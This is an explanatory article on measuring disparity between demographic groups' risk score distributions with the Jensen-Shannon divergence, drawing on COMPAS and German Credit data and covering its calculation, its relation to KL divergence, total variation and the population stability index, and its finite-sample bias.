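# Jensen-Shannon divergence as a measure of disparity between the risk scores of demographic groups

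## Risk scores, subgroups and what the audit compares

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two probability distributions are. In bits, it ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. One use is auditing statistical risk models, which help lenders, courts and hospitals estimate how likely a person is to default, reoffend or fall ill. An auditor finds the distribution of the model's scores within each demographic group, then uses the JSD to express the difference between groups as a single number.

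A risk score is the number a model gives a person, usually a probability from 0 to 1. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) describes the score's purpose as approximating the person's true risk, meaning the probability of the outcome given the model's inputs. A score of 0.3 for a loan applicant is an estimate that three in ten people with the same characteristics would default.

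Lenders use risk scores to approve or refuse applications, but Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023) point out in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* that a lender can instead use a score to set the price of a loan. They also note that the organisation that produces a score is often not the one that makes the decision. All three work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, which is in that position. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) found in *Machine Bias* that risk scores were in use in American courts at every stage from setting bond to sentencing. At the time, judges in nine states received the scores before passing sentence. Doctors have long used risk scores to inform their own judgement, and a hospital can also rank patients by score when it has more patients than places.

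### Subgroups and their score distributions

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, ethnicity or age, for which unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern. People who share a value of the attribute, or fall within the same range of values, form a subgroup. Scores can differ between subgroups even when the attribute is not one of the model's inputs, because other inputs can stand in for it, as a home address often does for ethnicity.

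Subgroups can also combine attributes, and the choice of combination matters. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, trained a model of reoffending to give white defendants and all other defendants similar average predictions. Gaps remained between men and women, and between the ethnic groups combined in the "all other" category. Age is also difficult because it has no ready-made categories. Petersen and colleagues, like most auditors, divided it into bins, which requires someone to choose the cutoffs.

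After defining the subgroups, the auditor needs the score distribution of each one, which is the share of its members at each score, or in each score bin if the scores are continuous. These distributions are usually shown as histograms. The best-known example comes from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant) that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, matched to their later arrest records. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* includes histograms of the scores from a sample that included 3,175 black and 2,103 white defendants. The white defendants cluster at the low scores, while the black defendants are spread almost evenly over all ten.

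A table in the *Demo* from the documentation of Responsibly, a software toolkit for fairness audits, lists 605 white and 365 black defendants at score 1, the lowest score. They make up 28.8% of the white group and 11.5% of the black group, whereas an even spread would put 10% of each group at each score. The comparison must use shares because the groups differ in size, and raw counts would reflect that difference as well as any difference in scores.

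The COMPAS data record re-arrest, which depends on where and whom the police patrol as well as on who reoffends. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) discuss this problem at length in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*. ProPublica's two-year file also contains a processing error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the file kept 998 reoffenders whom a consistent cut-off date would have excluded, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Since reoffenders tend to have higher scores, these extra cases probably also shift the histograms slightly upward.

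### The basic fairness criteria

Most fairness criteria for scores build on the selection rate and the base rate. The selection rate is the share of a subgroup whose score passes a decision threshold. ProPublica counted COMPAS scores of 5 or more as higher risk, and the selection rates calculated from its tables are 58.8% for black defendants and 34.8% for white defendants. Selection is unfavorable here, though it would be favorable in a university admissions model. The base rate is the share of a subgroup in which the predicted outcome occurs. In the same tables, without Barenstein's correction, it is 51.4% for black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants.

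Demographic parity means that a model's output should not depend on the protected attribute. It has a weak and a strong form, though terminology varies between authors. The weak form requires groups to match on a single summary figure, either the selection rate at a given threshold (a lender approves 40% of men and 40% of women) or the average score (0.2 for both men and women).

Strong demographic parity is the condition that the whole score distribution is the same in every subgroup. If 10% of men score below 0.1, so do 10% of women, and the same holds for every other range of scores. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, introduced the name. Writing S for the score and A for the protected attribute, their condition amounts to

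P(S > t | A = a) = P(S > t | A = b), for every threshold t and every pair of groups a and b.

Statisticians would say that S and A are independent, so Becker and colleagues call this criterion "independence". *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) presents the weak and strong forms side by side for insurance scores.

Other criteria also use what happened to people afterwards. Equal error rates means that the model makes each kind of mistake equally often in every subgroup. COMPAS fails this criterion badly at ProPublica's threshold. Among defendants who were not re-arrested, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants scored as higher risk. The opposite mistake, a low score for someone who later reoffended, was more common for white defendants (47.7% against 28.0%). ProPublica based its charge of racial bias mainly on these figures, and Barenstein's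 correction barely changes them.

Calibration within groups means that a score means the same thing in every group. If 500 men and 200 women have a score of 0.3, then 150 of the men and 60 of the women should default, and the same should hold at every other score. Petersen and colleagues regard calibration as central to risk modelling but not enough on its own. A model that gave every person the base rate of their group would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish between individuals within a group.

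### Why compare whole distributions?

Checking a selection rate is easier than comparing distributions, and it might be sufficient for testing demographic parity if an organisation never changed its threshold, but thresholds do change. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a university that adjusts its cut-off each year as the number of applicants changes, and a doctor who adjusts the threshold for a diagnosis based on a patient's family history.

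A model can meet a fairness test at one threshold and fail it at another. In a toy example from Han and colleagues, one group has two people with scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and another has two people with scores of 0.45 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, one person in each group passes, so the selection rates are equal. At 0.6, nobody in the first group passes and half of the second group does. (The paper prints a gap of 0.67 for this case, but its four scores give 0.5.) Disparities in error rates can also change with the threshold, as ProPublica found in its analysis of COMPAS scores. Black defendants who had not reoffended were about twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled high risk. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, they were three times as likely.

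Sometimes an audit has no threshold to check. Petersen and colleagues mention models whose eventual threshold is unknown at the time of the audit, and scores that inform a human decision without a formal rule. Rankings also lack a fixed threshold. If a clinic treats the highest-risk patients first, its effective threshold depends on how many places it has that week.

Strong demographic parity covers all of these cases, because if two score distributions are identical, so are the shares above any cut-off. Jiang and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the absolute gap between two groups' selection rates averages zero across all thresholds from 0 to 1, their score distributions are the same. An auditor who compares distributions is therefore checking every possible threshold, including ones no one has considered using yet.

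Average scores do not depend on a threshold, but two groups can have the same average and very different distributions. A developer who is judged on averages can therefore meet the target without achieving much parity. Han and colleagues describe a group of five people, four with a score of 0.4 and one with a score of 0.9, and a group of six people who all have a score of 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but if the threshold is also 0.5, only one person in the first group passes, while everybody in the second does. Han and colleagues also trained a neural network on US census data about employment, with a penalty for any difference between the average predictions for men and for women. The averages ended up almost equal, but the two distributions still had clearly different shapes.

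The remaining reason is practical, since an auditor needs only each person's score and subgroup to compare score distributions. The auditor does not need access to the model's internals, which a vendor may regard as a trade secret, or to know who defaulted or reoffended. Those outcomes may take years to observe, and some never can be, since an applicant whom the bank turns down has no loan to default on. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses this approach when outcomes are unavailable, measuring demographic parity by the distances between predictions for pairs of ethnic groups.

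### The German Credit data

Audits that use the JSD work in the same way. In *Bias Amplification Chains in ML-based Systems with an Application to Credit Scoring* (2024), Buda, Coraglia and colleagues applied a tool called BRIO to a credit model. BRIO takes the model's predictions and people's characteristics as input, and they chose the JSD to compare groups by sex, age and marital status. They used the German Credit data, one of the most popular test cases in the field. Of the 558 fairness articles that Fabris and colleagues surveyed, 35 used it and 81 used COMPAS.

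The German Credit data describe 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975, 700 of them good and 300 bad. They are a poor guide to lending today, partly because they are old. They also cover only people who got a loan, and their base rates are artificial because whoever compiled them deliberately included a far larger share of bad loans than the bank really had.

The widely used version also has what the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition, calls "severe errors" in its coding. The worst for a fairness audit is in the variable that combines sex and marital status, where single men share a code with women who are or have been married. These men and women cannot be separated, so a JSD "between men and women" on these data does not compare men with women. Buda and colleagues remark that all the women in their file are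 married, as one would expect from a faulty code table, though they acknowledge the limitations of the data and use them only to demonstrate a method. Age is less of a problem because the file records it in years.

### What the comparison tests

A comparison of score distributions tests only for strong demographic parity, which holds for the distributions being compared if and only if their JSD is zero. The calculation does not use outcomes, so it cannot show whether error rates are equal or whether the scores are calibrated.

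The divergence also doesn't explain why the distributions differ. For this reason, Becker and colleagues write "disparity measure" rather than "fairness measure". They argue that even a large disparity may have a legitimate explanation and that judging it requires a closer look at the causes. ProPublica took a similar view of its own histograms and fitted a regression. It found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score when prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex were held constant, a result that Northpointe disputes. Age was the strongest predictor in that regression, with defendants under 25 two and a half times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score.

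Petersen and colleagues construct a case in which two groups of equal size have base rates of two thirds and one third, and the model gives every person exactly their true risk. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the two score distributions are far apart and the JSD between them is well above zero.

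## How the Jensen-Shannon divergence is calculated

Suppose a model sorts people into low, medium and high scores. In one subgroup, 50% of people score low, 30% medium and 20% high, which gives the distribution P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). In the other, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%, which gives Q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The JSD between P and Q is about 0.043 bits. The calculation starts from an older measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

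### The Kullback-Leibler divergence

The KL divergence dates from a 1951 paper by Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. For each score bin, the auditor divides the first group's share by the second group's share, takes the logarithm, and multiplies it by the first group's share. Adding up the bins gives

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two groups' shares in bin i. Logarithms to base 2 give an answer in bits. In the example, the low bin contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3) = 0.368 and the high bin contributes 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4) = −0.2. The medium bin contributes nothing because the shares are equal. The total is 0.168 bits. Single bins can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical.

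The logarithm of pᵢ/qᵢ measures how strongly a score in bin i indicates that a person belongs to the first group rather than the second. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over people in the first group.

Because the average covers only the first group, the order of the groups matters. In the example, KL(P‖Q) is 0.168 bits and KL(Q‖P) is 0.179 bits. If nobody in the first group had a high score, so P were (0.5, 0.5, 0), KL(P‖Q) would be 0.737 bits but KL(Q‖P) would be infinite, because the formula would divide 0.4 by zero. Empty bins are common in small subgroups, and adding one person from the first group to the empty bin would make the result finite.

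An asymmetric measure such as the KL divergence makes sense when one distribution is the standard for the other. In *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool*, Coraglia, Genco and colleagues (2024) use it to compare a model's behaviour with an ideal that the auditor has specified. Because the KL divergence can be infinite, they rescale it as 1 − exp(−KL), which cannot exceed 1. They use the JSD to compare two demographic groups, because neither group is the standard for the other.

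### Comparing each group with the midpoint

Jianhua Lin introduced the JSD in 1991, in *Divergence Measures Based on the Shannon Entropy*. Instead of comparing the groups directly, it compares each of them with the midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, the distribution that would result from pooling equal numbers of people from both. The JSD is the average of the two KL divergences:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

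In the example, the calculation looks like this:

| | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Second group, Q | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Midpoint, M | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| p × log₂(p/m) | 0.161 | 0 | −0.117 | 0.044 |
| q × log₂(q/m) | −0.125 | 0 | 0.166 | 0.042 |

The average of the last two totals is 0.043 bits. Swapping the groups swaps the last two rows and leaves the average unchanged.

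The midpoint also removes the problem of empty bins. A group's share in a bin is at most twice the midpoint's share, so the ratio inside the logarithm is at most 2 and the logarithm is at most 1. The JSD therefore never exceeds 1 bit. If a bin is empty in one group, it adds half of the other group's share to the JSD. With P = (0.5, 0.5, 0), for example, the high bin adds 0.2, and the JSD is 0.236 bits.

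A second formula gives the same number. The Shannon entropy of a distribution, H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures how spread out it is. Entropy is zero if everybody has the same score, and with three bins it reaches its maximum of 1.585 bits if each bin holds a third of the people. Splitting the logarithms in the JSD formula into differences and collecting the terms gives

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)].

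In the example, H(P) is 1.485 bits. H(Q) and H(M) are both 1.571 bits, because Q and M contain the same three shares in a different order. The average of H(P) and H(Q) is 1.528 bits, and subtracting it from H(M) again gives 0.043.

When two groups have different distributions, the pooled distribution has higher entropy, meaning it is more spread out, than the groups' distributions have on average. The JSD is the size of that increase. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (Jakšić, 2018) describes it as a measure of how concave the entropy function is. The JSD is named after Johan Jensen, whose inequality for concave functions guarantees that the increase is never negative, and Claude Shannon, whose entropy it uses.

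### Bits, nats and square roots

Two published figures for the same pair of distributions can differ by a factor of five or more, for two reasons. The first is the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms give the JSD in nats, and one bit is ln 2, about 0.693 nats. The example's 0.043 bits is therefore 0.030 nats, and the maximum is 0.693 nats instead of 1 bit. Amazon Web Services' *Jensen-Shannon Divergence (JS)*, a documentation page for its fairness-auditing software, gives the range in nats. A formula with a plain "log", like the one in Lee and colleagues, doesn't specify the unit.

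The second reason is that some people report the square root of the JSD, the Jensen-Shannon distance. Taking the square root of a number between 0 and 1 makes it larger, and the effect is greatest for small values, which audits usually produce.

| What the report gives | Value in the example | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence in bits | 0.043 | 1 |
| Divergence in nats | 0.030 | 0.693 |
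| Distance, base 2 | 0.207 | 1 |
| Distance, natural logarithm | 0.172 | 0.833 |

The divergence and the distance are easy to confuse when using software. The `jensenshannon` function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the distance, and it uses natural logarithms unless the user asks for another base. With the example's distributions it returns 0.172, and an auditor who took this for the divergence in bits would report four times the correct value. A user of philentropy, a package for the statistical language R, reported on GitHub that its Jensen-Shannon "distance" was really the divergence.

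The Jensen-Shannon distance is defined as the square root of the JSD because the JSD itself is not a metric. A metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going from P to Q by way of a third distribution R can never be shorter than going directly. Jakšić gives a counterexample. Suppose one group has only low scores, another has only high scores, and a third is split equally between the two. The JSD between the first two is 1 bit, but each is only 0.311 bits from the third, and the two steps add up to 0.623. The square roots satisfy the inequality here, since the two steps of 0.558 add up to more than the direct distance of 1.

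Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, introduced the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) as a metric, up to a constant factor. The JSD itself is not a metric, although Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, call it both a metric and the square of a metric in the same sentence.

A single figure is easy to convert between divergence and distance, but an average is not. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a paper on demographic targets for generative models, warns that taking the square root of an average can give a different result from averaging the square roots. If two pairs of subgroups have JSDs of 0.01 and 0.09, their average is 0.05, and its square root is 0.224. The average of the two distances, 0.1 and 0.3, is 0.2. An auditor who wants the average distance must calculate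 it from the individual pairs. A maximum or minimum can be converted directly, because taking square roots does not change the order of the pairs.

### More than two subgroups

Ethnicity and age usually produce more than two subgroups. One approach is to calculate the JSD for every pair, which means ten comparisons for five subgroups, and then summarise the results. BRIO lets the user choose the maximum, the minimum or the average.

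Lee and colleagues instead use the multi-group JSD, which compares every subgroup with the pooled distribution of all the people in the data:

multi-group JSD = Σ πₐ KL(Pₐ‖P̄).

Here πₐ is subgroup a's share of all people, Pₐ is its score distribution and P̄ is the pooled distribution. As before, the result equals the entropy of the pooled distribution minus the average entropy of the subgroups' distributions, but the average is now weighted by subgroup size.

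With two groups, the formula gives the ordinary JSD only when the groups are the same size, which makes the pooled distribution the midpoint. If the first group in the example made up 80% of the people and the second 20%, the pooled distribution would be (0.46, 0.3, 0.24), and the multi-group JSD would be 0.028 bits instead of 0.043, even though the score distributions within the groups would be the same.

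The maximum also changes, to the entropy of the group sizes. This is 1 bit for two equal groups and 1.585 bits for three, so the multi-group JSD can exceed 1. For two groups that make up 95% and 5% of the people, the maximum is only 0.286 bits. If those groups had no scores in common, the multi-group JSD would therefore still be low, while the pairwise JSD would be 1.

### What a score reveals about group membership

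The multi-group JSD is also the mutual information between a person's score and their subgroup. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Writing S for the score and A for the subgroup, its definition is

I(S; A) = Σ P(s, a) log₂ [ P(s, a) / (P(s) P(a)) ],

with the sum running over every combination of score and subgroup. The probability P(s, a) that a person belongs to subgroup a and has score s is πₐ × Pₐ(s). Substituting this into the formula, πₐ cancels inside the logarithm because P(a) is also πₐ. What remains is Σ πₐ Σ Pₐ(s) log₂ [Pₐ(s)/P̄(s)], which is the multi-group JSD.

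*Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, from the documentation of the information theory software package dit, illustrates the two-group case with urns. Someone picks one of two urns at random and draws a coloured ball from it. The JSD is the information that the ball's colour provides about which urn it came from. In an audit, the urns correspond to the subgroups and the colours to the scores.

In the example, a score gives an observer little information about which group a person belongs to, only 0.043 bits on average. An observer who knows that the two groups are equally large starts with one bit of uncertainty. A low score raises the probability of the first group from 50% to 62.5%, a medium score leaves it at 50%, and a high score lowers it to 33.3%. The remaining uncertainty is 0.954, 1 and 0.918 bits respectively. Low scores make up 40% of the total and the other two 30% each, so the average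 remaining uncertainty is 0.957 bits, which is 0.043 bits less than before the observer saw the score.

Even so, a small value in bits can go with a gap in selection rates that most people would consider large.

### From the divergence to selection rates

Total variation distance connects the JSD to selection rates. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, which here means any set of scores. For binned scores it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

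TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

In the example, this is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. The set with the largest difference is the low bin, which contains 50% of one group and 30% of the other.

People pass a threshold when their scores fall in the set of scores above it, so the gap between two groups' selection rates can never exceed the total variation distance between their score distributions, at any threshold. In *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024) measure fairness by total variation and note that it also limits the demographic parity gap of any classifier built on the same output.

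In the example, the gap in selection rates reaches the limit. Selecting only people with high scores gives rates of 20% and 40%, and selecting those with medium or high scores gives 50% and 70%, so both gaps are 0.2. In other cases the limit is higher than any gap a threshold can produce, because total variation also considers sets of scores that no threshold would select. If the distributions were (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the total variation distance would be 0.3, which is the difference in the medium bin, but both thresholds would produce a gap of 0.15.

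With binned scores, the guarantee covers only thresholds at the edges of the bins. Two groups can have equal shares in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6, even if most of one group's scores in that bin are below 0.5 and most of the other's are above it. A threshold of 0.5 would then produce a gap that the binned distributions do not show. The guarantee applies to the population distributions, so an auditor working from a sample must allow for sampling error.

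An auditor who has only the JSD can still put limits on the total variation distance:

JSD in bits ≤ TV ≤ √(2 × JSD in nats).

Jakšić proves both inequalities. For the left one, take a bin where the first group's share p is at least as large as the second group's share q. With m = (p + q)/2, its contribution to the JSD is

½ [p log₂(p/m) − q log₂(m/q)].

Since m² is at least pq, m/q is at least p/m. Replacing log₂(m/q) with log₂(p/m) therefore cannot lower the bin's contribution, and it leaves ½(p − q) log₂(p/m). This logarithm is at most 1, so the bin contributes at most ½(p − q). The same argument works with the groups reversed, and adding these bounds over all the bins gives the total variation distance.

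The right-hand inequality follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that the KL divergence in nats is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. Since M lies halfway between P and Q, its total variation distance from each is TV/2. Both KL divergences in the JSD are therefore at least 2 × (TV/2)² = TV²/2. Their average, the JSD, is then also at least TV²/2, which rearranges to give the limit.

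In the example, the two limits are 0.043 and 0.243, and the true value is 0.2. The upper limit is more useful to an auditor. Even a JSD of 0.01 bits allows a gap in selection rates of up to 11.8 percentage points. Actual gaps can come close to this limit, since selection rates of 44% and 56% have a JSD of just over 0.01 bits.

When the JSD is above 0.5 nats (0.72 bits), the upper limit exceeds 1 and is useless, because no gap can be larger than 1. Briët and Harremoës prove a tighter bound in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008). In bits, it implies that the JSD is at least 1 − h(½ + TV/2), where h(x) is the entropy of a yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability x. This bound hardly differs from Jakšić's for small divergences, but it remains informative up to the maximum JSD of 1 bit.

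### Yes/no outputs

Some audits apply the JSD to decisions rather than scores. Coraglia and colleagues, for instance, set a threshold of 550 on their credit score and label everyone at or above it "Good" and everyone else "Bad" before beginning their fairness analysis. Each group's distribution then has only two bins, and a single number, the selection rate, determines both. For selection rates a and b, the entropy formula becomes

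JSD = h((a + b)/2) − ½ [h(a) + h(b)].

The selection rates from ProPublica's COMPAS tables, 58.8% for black defendants and 34.8% for white defendants, give a JSD of 0.042 bits. The total variation distance is the gap between the rates, 0.24. Here the JSD adds no information to the two rates, which are much easier to interpret. The JSD also depends on more than the gap, since rates of 24% and 0% differ by the same 24 points but give a JSD of 0.132 bits.

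Applying a threshold also discards some of the difference between the groups. Zhao and Gordon cite a result that processing data cannot increase a divergence of this type. In the three-score example, the JSD between the groups' scores is 0.043 bits. The JSD between decisions is 0.035 bits if only people with high scores are selected, and 0.030 bits if people with medium or high scores are selected. A low JSD between decisions therefore does not establish that the scores have similar distributions.

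### The population stability index

Banks already have a measure for comparing score distributions. The population stability index (PSI) compares the people a lender scores today with those it used to develop the model, as a check on whether the population has changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes it as "something of an industry standard". Its formula is

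PSI(P, Q) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

which, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, point out, is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The PSI is therefore symmetric. For the example it is 0.241.

The sum of the two directions is infinite if either one is, so empty bins remain a problem. Suppose 2% of one group and nobody in the other falls in the top score bin. An auditor can replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends on the number chosen. This bin alone adds 0.105 to the PSI if the zero is replaced with 0.0001, and 0.198 if it is replaced with 0.000001. The same bin adds 0.01 bits to the JSD, which needs no substitute. Karasan and Hekimoğlu call this a practical advantage where sparse bins are common, and they propose the JSD as an alternative to the PSI for monitoring default probabilities.

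The PSI has no upper limit, and neither it nor its square root is a metric. Cook shows in *Turning K-L divergence into a metric* that the triangle inequality fails, using numbers that could be selection rates. The PSI between 10% and 20% plus the PSI between 20% and 30% is 0.135, while the PSI between 10% and 30% is 0.270.

Sudjianto and Burakov prefer the PSI for monitoring because it reacts more strongly to change, and missing a real shift in the population is worse than a false alarm. Lenders also have decades of experience with its values. For comparisons between protected groups, they recommend the JSD because it is stable and its square root is a metric. This division seems sensible, since subgroups can be small and an audit may compare many pairs of them, so one empty bin should not determine the result.

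The PSI's usual cut-offs do not apply to the JSD, and sources disagree on what they are. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data quality measures for medical AI, counts a PSI above 0.2 as a significant change, while Sudjianto and Burakov use 0.10. Karasan and Hekimoğlu show that when two distributions are close, the JSD in nats is about one eighth of the PSI. In the example, one eighth of the PSI of 0.241 is 0.0301, and the JSD is 0.0296 nats. A PSI of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a JSD of only about 0.025 nats, or 0.036 bits. An auditor who used 0.2 as the limit for the JSD in bits would accept selection rates of 80% and 30%, which have a JSD of 0.191 bits.

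## Estimating the divergence from a finite sample

An auditor has the scores of a sample of people, such as last year's loan applicants, and wants to draw conclusions about the population they came from. Even if two subgroups have the same true score distribution, their samples will differ by chance, and the JSD reflects chance differences as well as real ones. Its value also depends on how the auditor turns individual scores into a distribution.

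### Bins and smoothed curves

COMPAS scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so each score can have its own bin. Predicted probabilities are continuous, so the auditor has to choose the bin edges. Equal-width bins, for example with edges at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, are easy to read but work badly when most scores are close together. Default probabilities between 1% and 10% are common in lending, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Ten equal-width bins would put almost all borrowers in this range in the first bin, so the JSD would be close to zero even if most people in one group had a probability of 2% and most in the other had 8%.

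Equal-count bins avoid this by placing the edges so that each bin holds the same number of people. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend them for default probabilities, unless the lender has rating grades that can serve as bins. Both groups must use the same edges, because if an auditor divided each group into its own tenths, every bin would contain 10% of each group and the JSD would be zero regardless of the scores. The simplest solution is to calculate the edges from both groups' pooled scores, although a large group will then influence them more than a small one.

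Another option is a smoothed density curve, which places a small bump at each person's score and averages the bumps. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) uses these curves to compare groups in the COMPAS data and in Adult, a US census dataset on income, and treats more overlap as a sign of better group fairness. The JSD between two curves is an integral instead of a sum. The width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, plays the role of bin width. Both groups should have the same bandwidth, because different amounts of smoothing would make identical distributions look different.

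### Why merging bins lowers the JSD

Merging two bins can lower the JSD or leave it unchanged, but it can never raise it. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing data cannot increase a divergence of this type. DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, give a formula that shows what is lost:

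JSD before merging = JSD after merging + (share of people in the merged bin) × (JSD within the merged bin).

The last term compares how the two groups are distributed between the original bins, considering only people in the merged bin and weighting each group by its share of them. It cannot be negative because a JSD is never negative. In the three-score example from the previous section, with P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), merging the medium and high bins reduces the JSD from 0.043 to 0.030 bits. The merged bin holds 60% of people, averaged over the two groups, and the JSD within it is 0.021 bits, so the product of the two gives the lost 0.012 bits. Merging would not reduce the JSD if the proportions of medium and high scores within the merged bin were the same in both groups.

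The rule applies only when the new bins are combinations of the old ones. Going from ten equal-width bins to five merges neighbouring pairs, but going from ten to seven moves the edges, so the JSD could rise.

A low JSD from an audit with three bins is therefore weak evidence of parity. A high JSD from an audit with hundreds of bins is equally weak evidence of disparity, because narrow bins pick up chance differences as well as real ones. If the bins are so narrow that no two people share one, the groups do not overlap and the JSD is 1 bit, whatever the true distributions are. Smoothing doesn't remove the problem. *The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2023) finds that a related measure based on kernels, the functions that produce the bumps in a density curve, also reaches its maximum when the bandwidth is close to zero.

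### Why the estimate is too high

Suppose two groups have the same true distribution. The JSD between their samples is zero only if the two groups' shares match in every bin. Any mismatch makes it positive, so its average over many samples is above zero.

The size of this bias follows from a short calculation. Let pᵢ be the true share in bin i, and let p̂ᵢ and q̂ᵢ be the shares in the two samples. When the sample shares are close together, expanding the logarithms in the JSD formula gives

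JSD ≈ ⅛ Σ (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² / pᵢ nats.

In a sample of n people, the share in bin i has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. The two samples are independent, so their variances add up, and the average of (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). Dividing by pᵢ leaves (1 − pᵢ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). Since the shares pᵢ add up to 1, the sum of (1 − pᵢ) over k bins is k − 1. The expected JSD between two identical groups is therefore about

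(k − 1)/8 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) nats.

With ten bins and 500 people in each group, this is 9/8 × 0.004 = 0.0045 nats, or about 0.0065 bits. The size of the smaller group has the most effect. If one group had 50 people and the other 500, the expected value would be 0.036 bits, equivalent to a PSI of about 0.2. Adding any number of people to the larger group could not reduce it below 0.032 bits. For the much larger groups in ProPublica's COMPAS histograms, the bias is 0.0013 bits.

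Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked the approximation by simulating 10,000 pairs of samples with ten bins, and the average JSD was 0.0023 nats, as their theory predicted. (They give the sample size as 500 per group, but 0.0023 is the expected value for 1,000.)

Entropy also explains the bias. A small sample tends to miss some of the rarer scores, so it looks less spread out than its population and its entropy is too low on average. The pooled distribution draws on more people, so its entropy is underestimated by less. The divergence is the pooled entropy minus the groups' average entropy, so the estimate comes out too high. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives the bias this way for word frequencies.

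The estimate is also too high on average when the groups do differ, provided the bins are fixed in advance. The multi-group JSD has the same bias. For g subgroups with identical distributions and N people in total, its expected value is about (k − 1)(g − 1)/(2N) nats, so dividing the same people into more subgroups, such as narrower age bins, increases it. Small samples also bias the classification metrics behind several common fairness criteria, as *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) discusses.

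### How many bins to use

Using more bins captures more of the real difference between two groups but also adds noise. Karasan and Hekimoğlu say that credit risk models typically use 10 to 20 bins. They recommend an expected count of at least five people from each group in every bin, or ten to be cautious, and suggest merging neighbouring bins that fall short. They also advise reporting results for several numbers of bins, which seems a good habit in any audit.

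Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, analyse the same trade-off for a detector that sorts the words of a text into k levels of predictability and compares how often one level follows another. The error from using too few levels shrinks in proportion to 1/k, while the error from limited data grows with k. The best k rises only with the fifth root of the amount of data, so it doubles when the data increases 32-fold. That exponent doesn't apply to score histograms, because a table of transitions has k² cells to fill and a histogram has only k.

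### Testing for a difference

A significance test asks how often two identical groups would produce a JSD at least as high as the one observed. The quickest method uses the chi-square distribution, which describes sums of squared random errors. Karasan and Hekimoğlu show that if the true distributions are the same, the JSD in nats behaves approximately like

⅛ × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) × χ²,

where χ² follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Its mean is k − 1, which gives the bias formula again. With ten bins, χ² exceeds 16.9 in 5% of cases. For two groups of 500, the JSD must therefore be above 0.0085 nats, or 0.0122 bits, to be significant at the 5% level. The approximation needs enough people in every bin, and Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 in the smaller group.

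A permutation test works with smaller samples. The auditor shuffles the group labels at random, so that each person keeps their score but may change groups, and recalculates the JSD. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled results that are at least as high as the original. Bin edges based on the pooled scores stay the same after each shuffle. The test also works for summaries such as the highest pairwise JSD, as long as the auditor recalculates the same summary each time.

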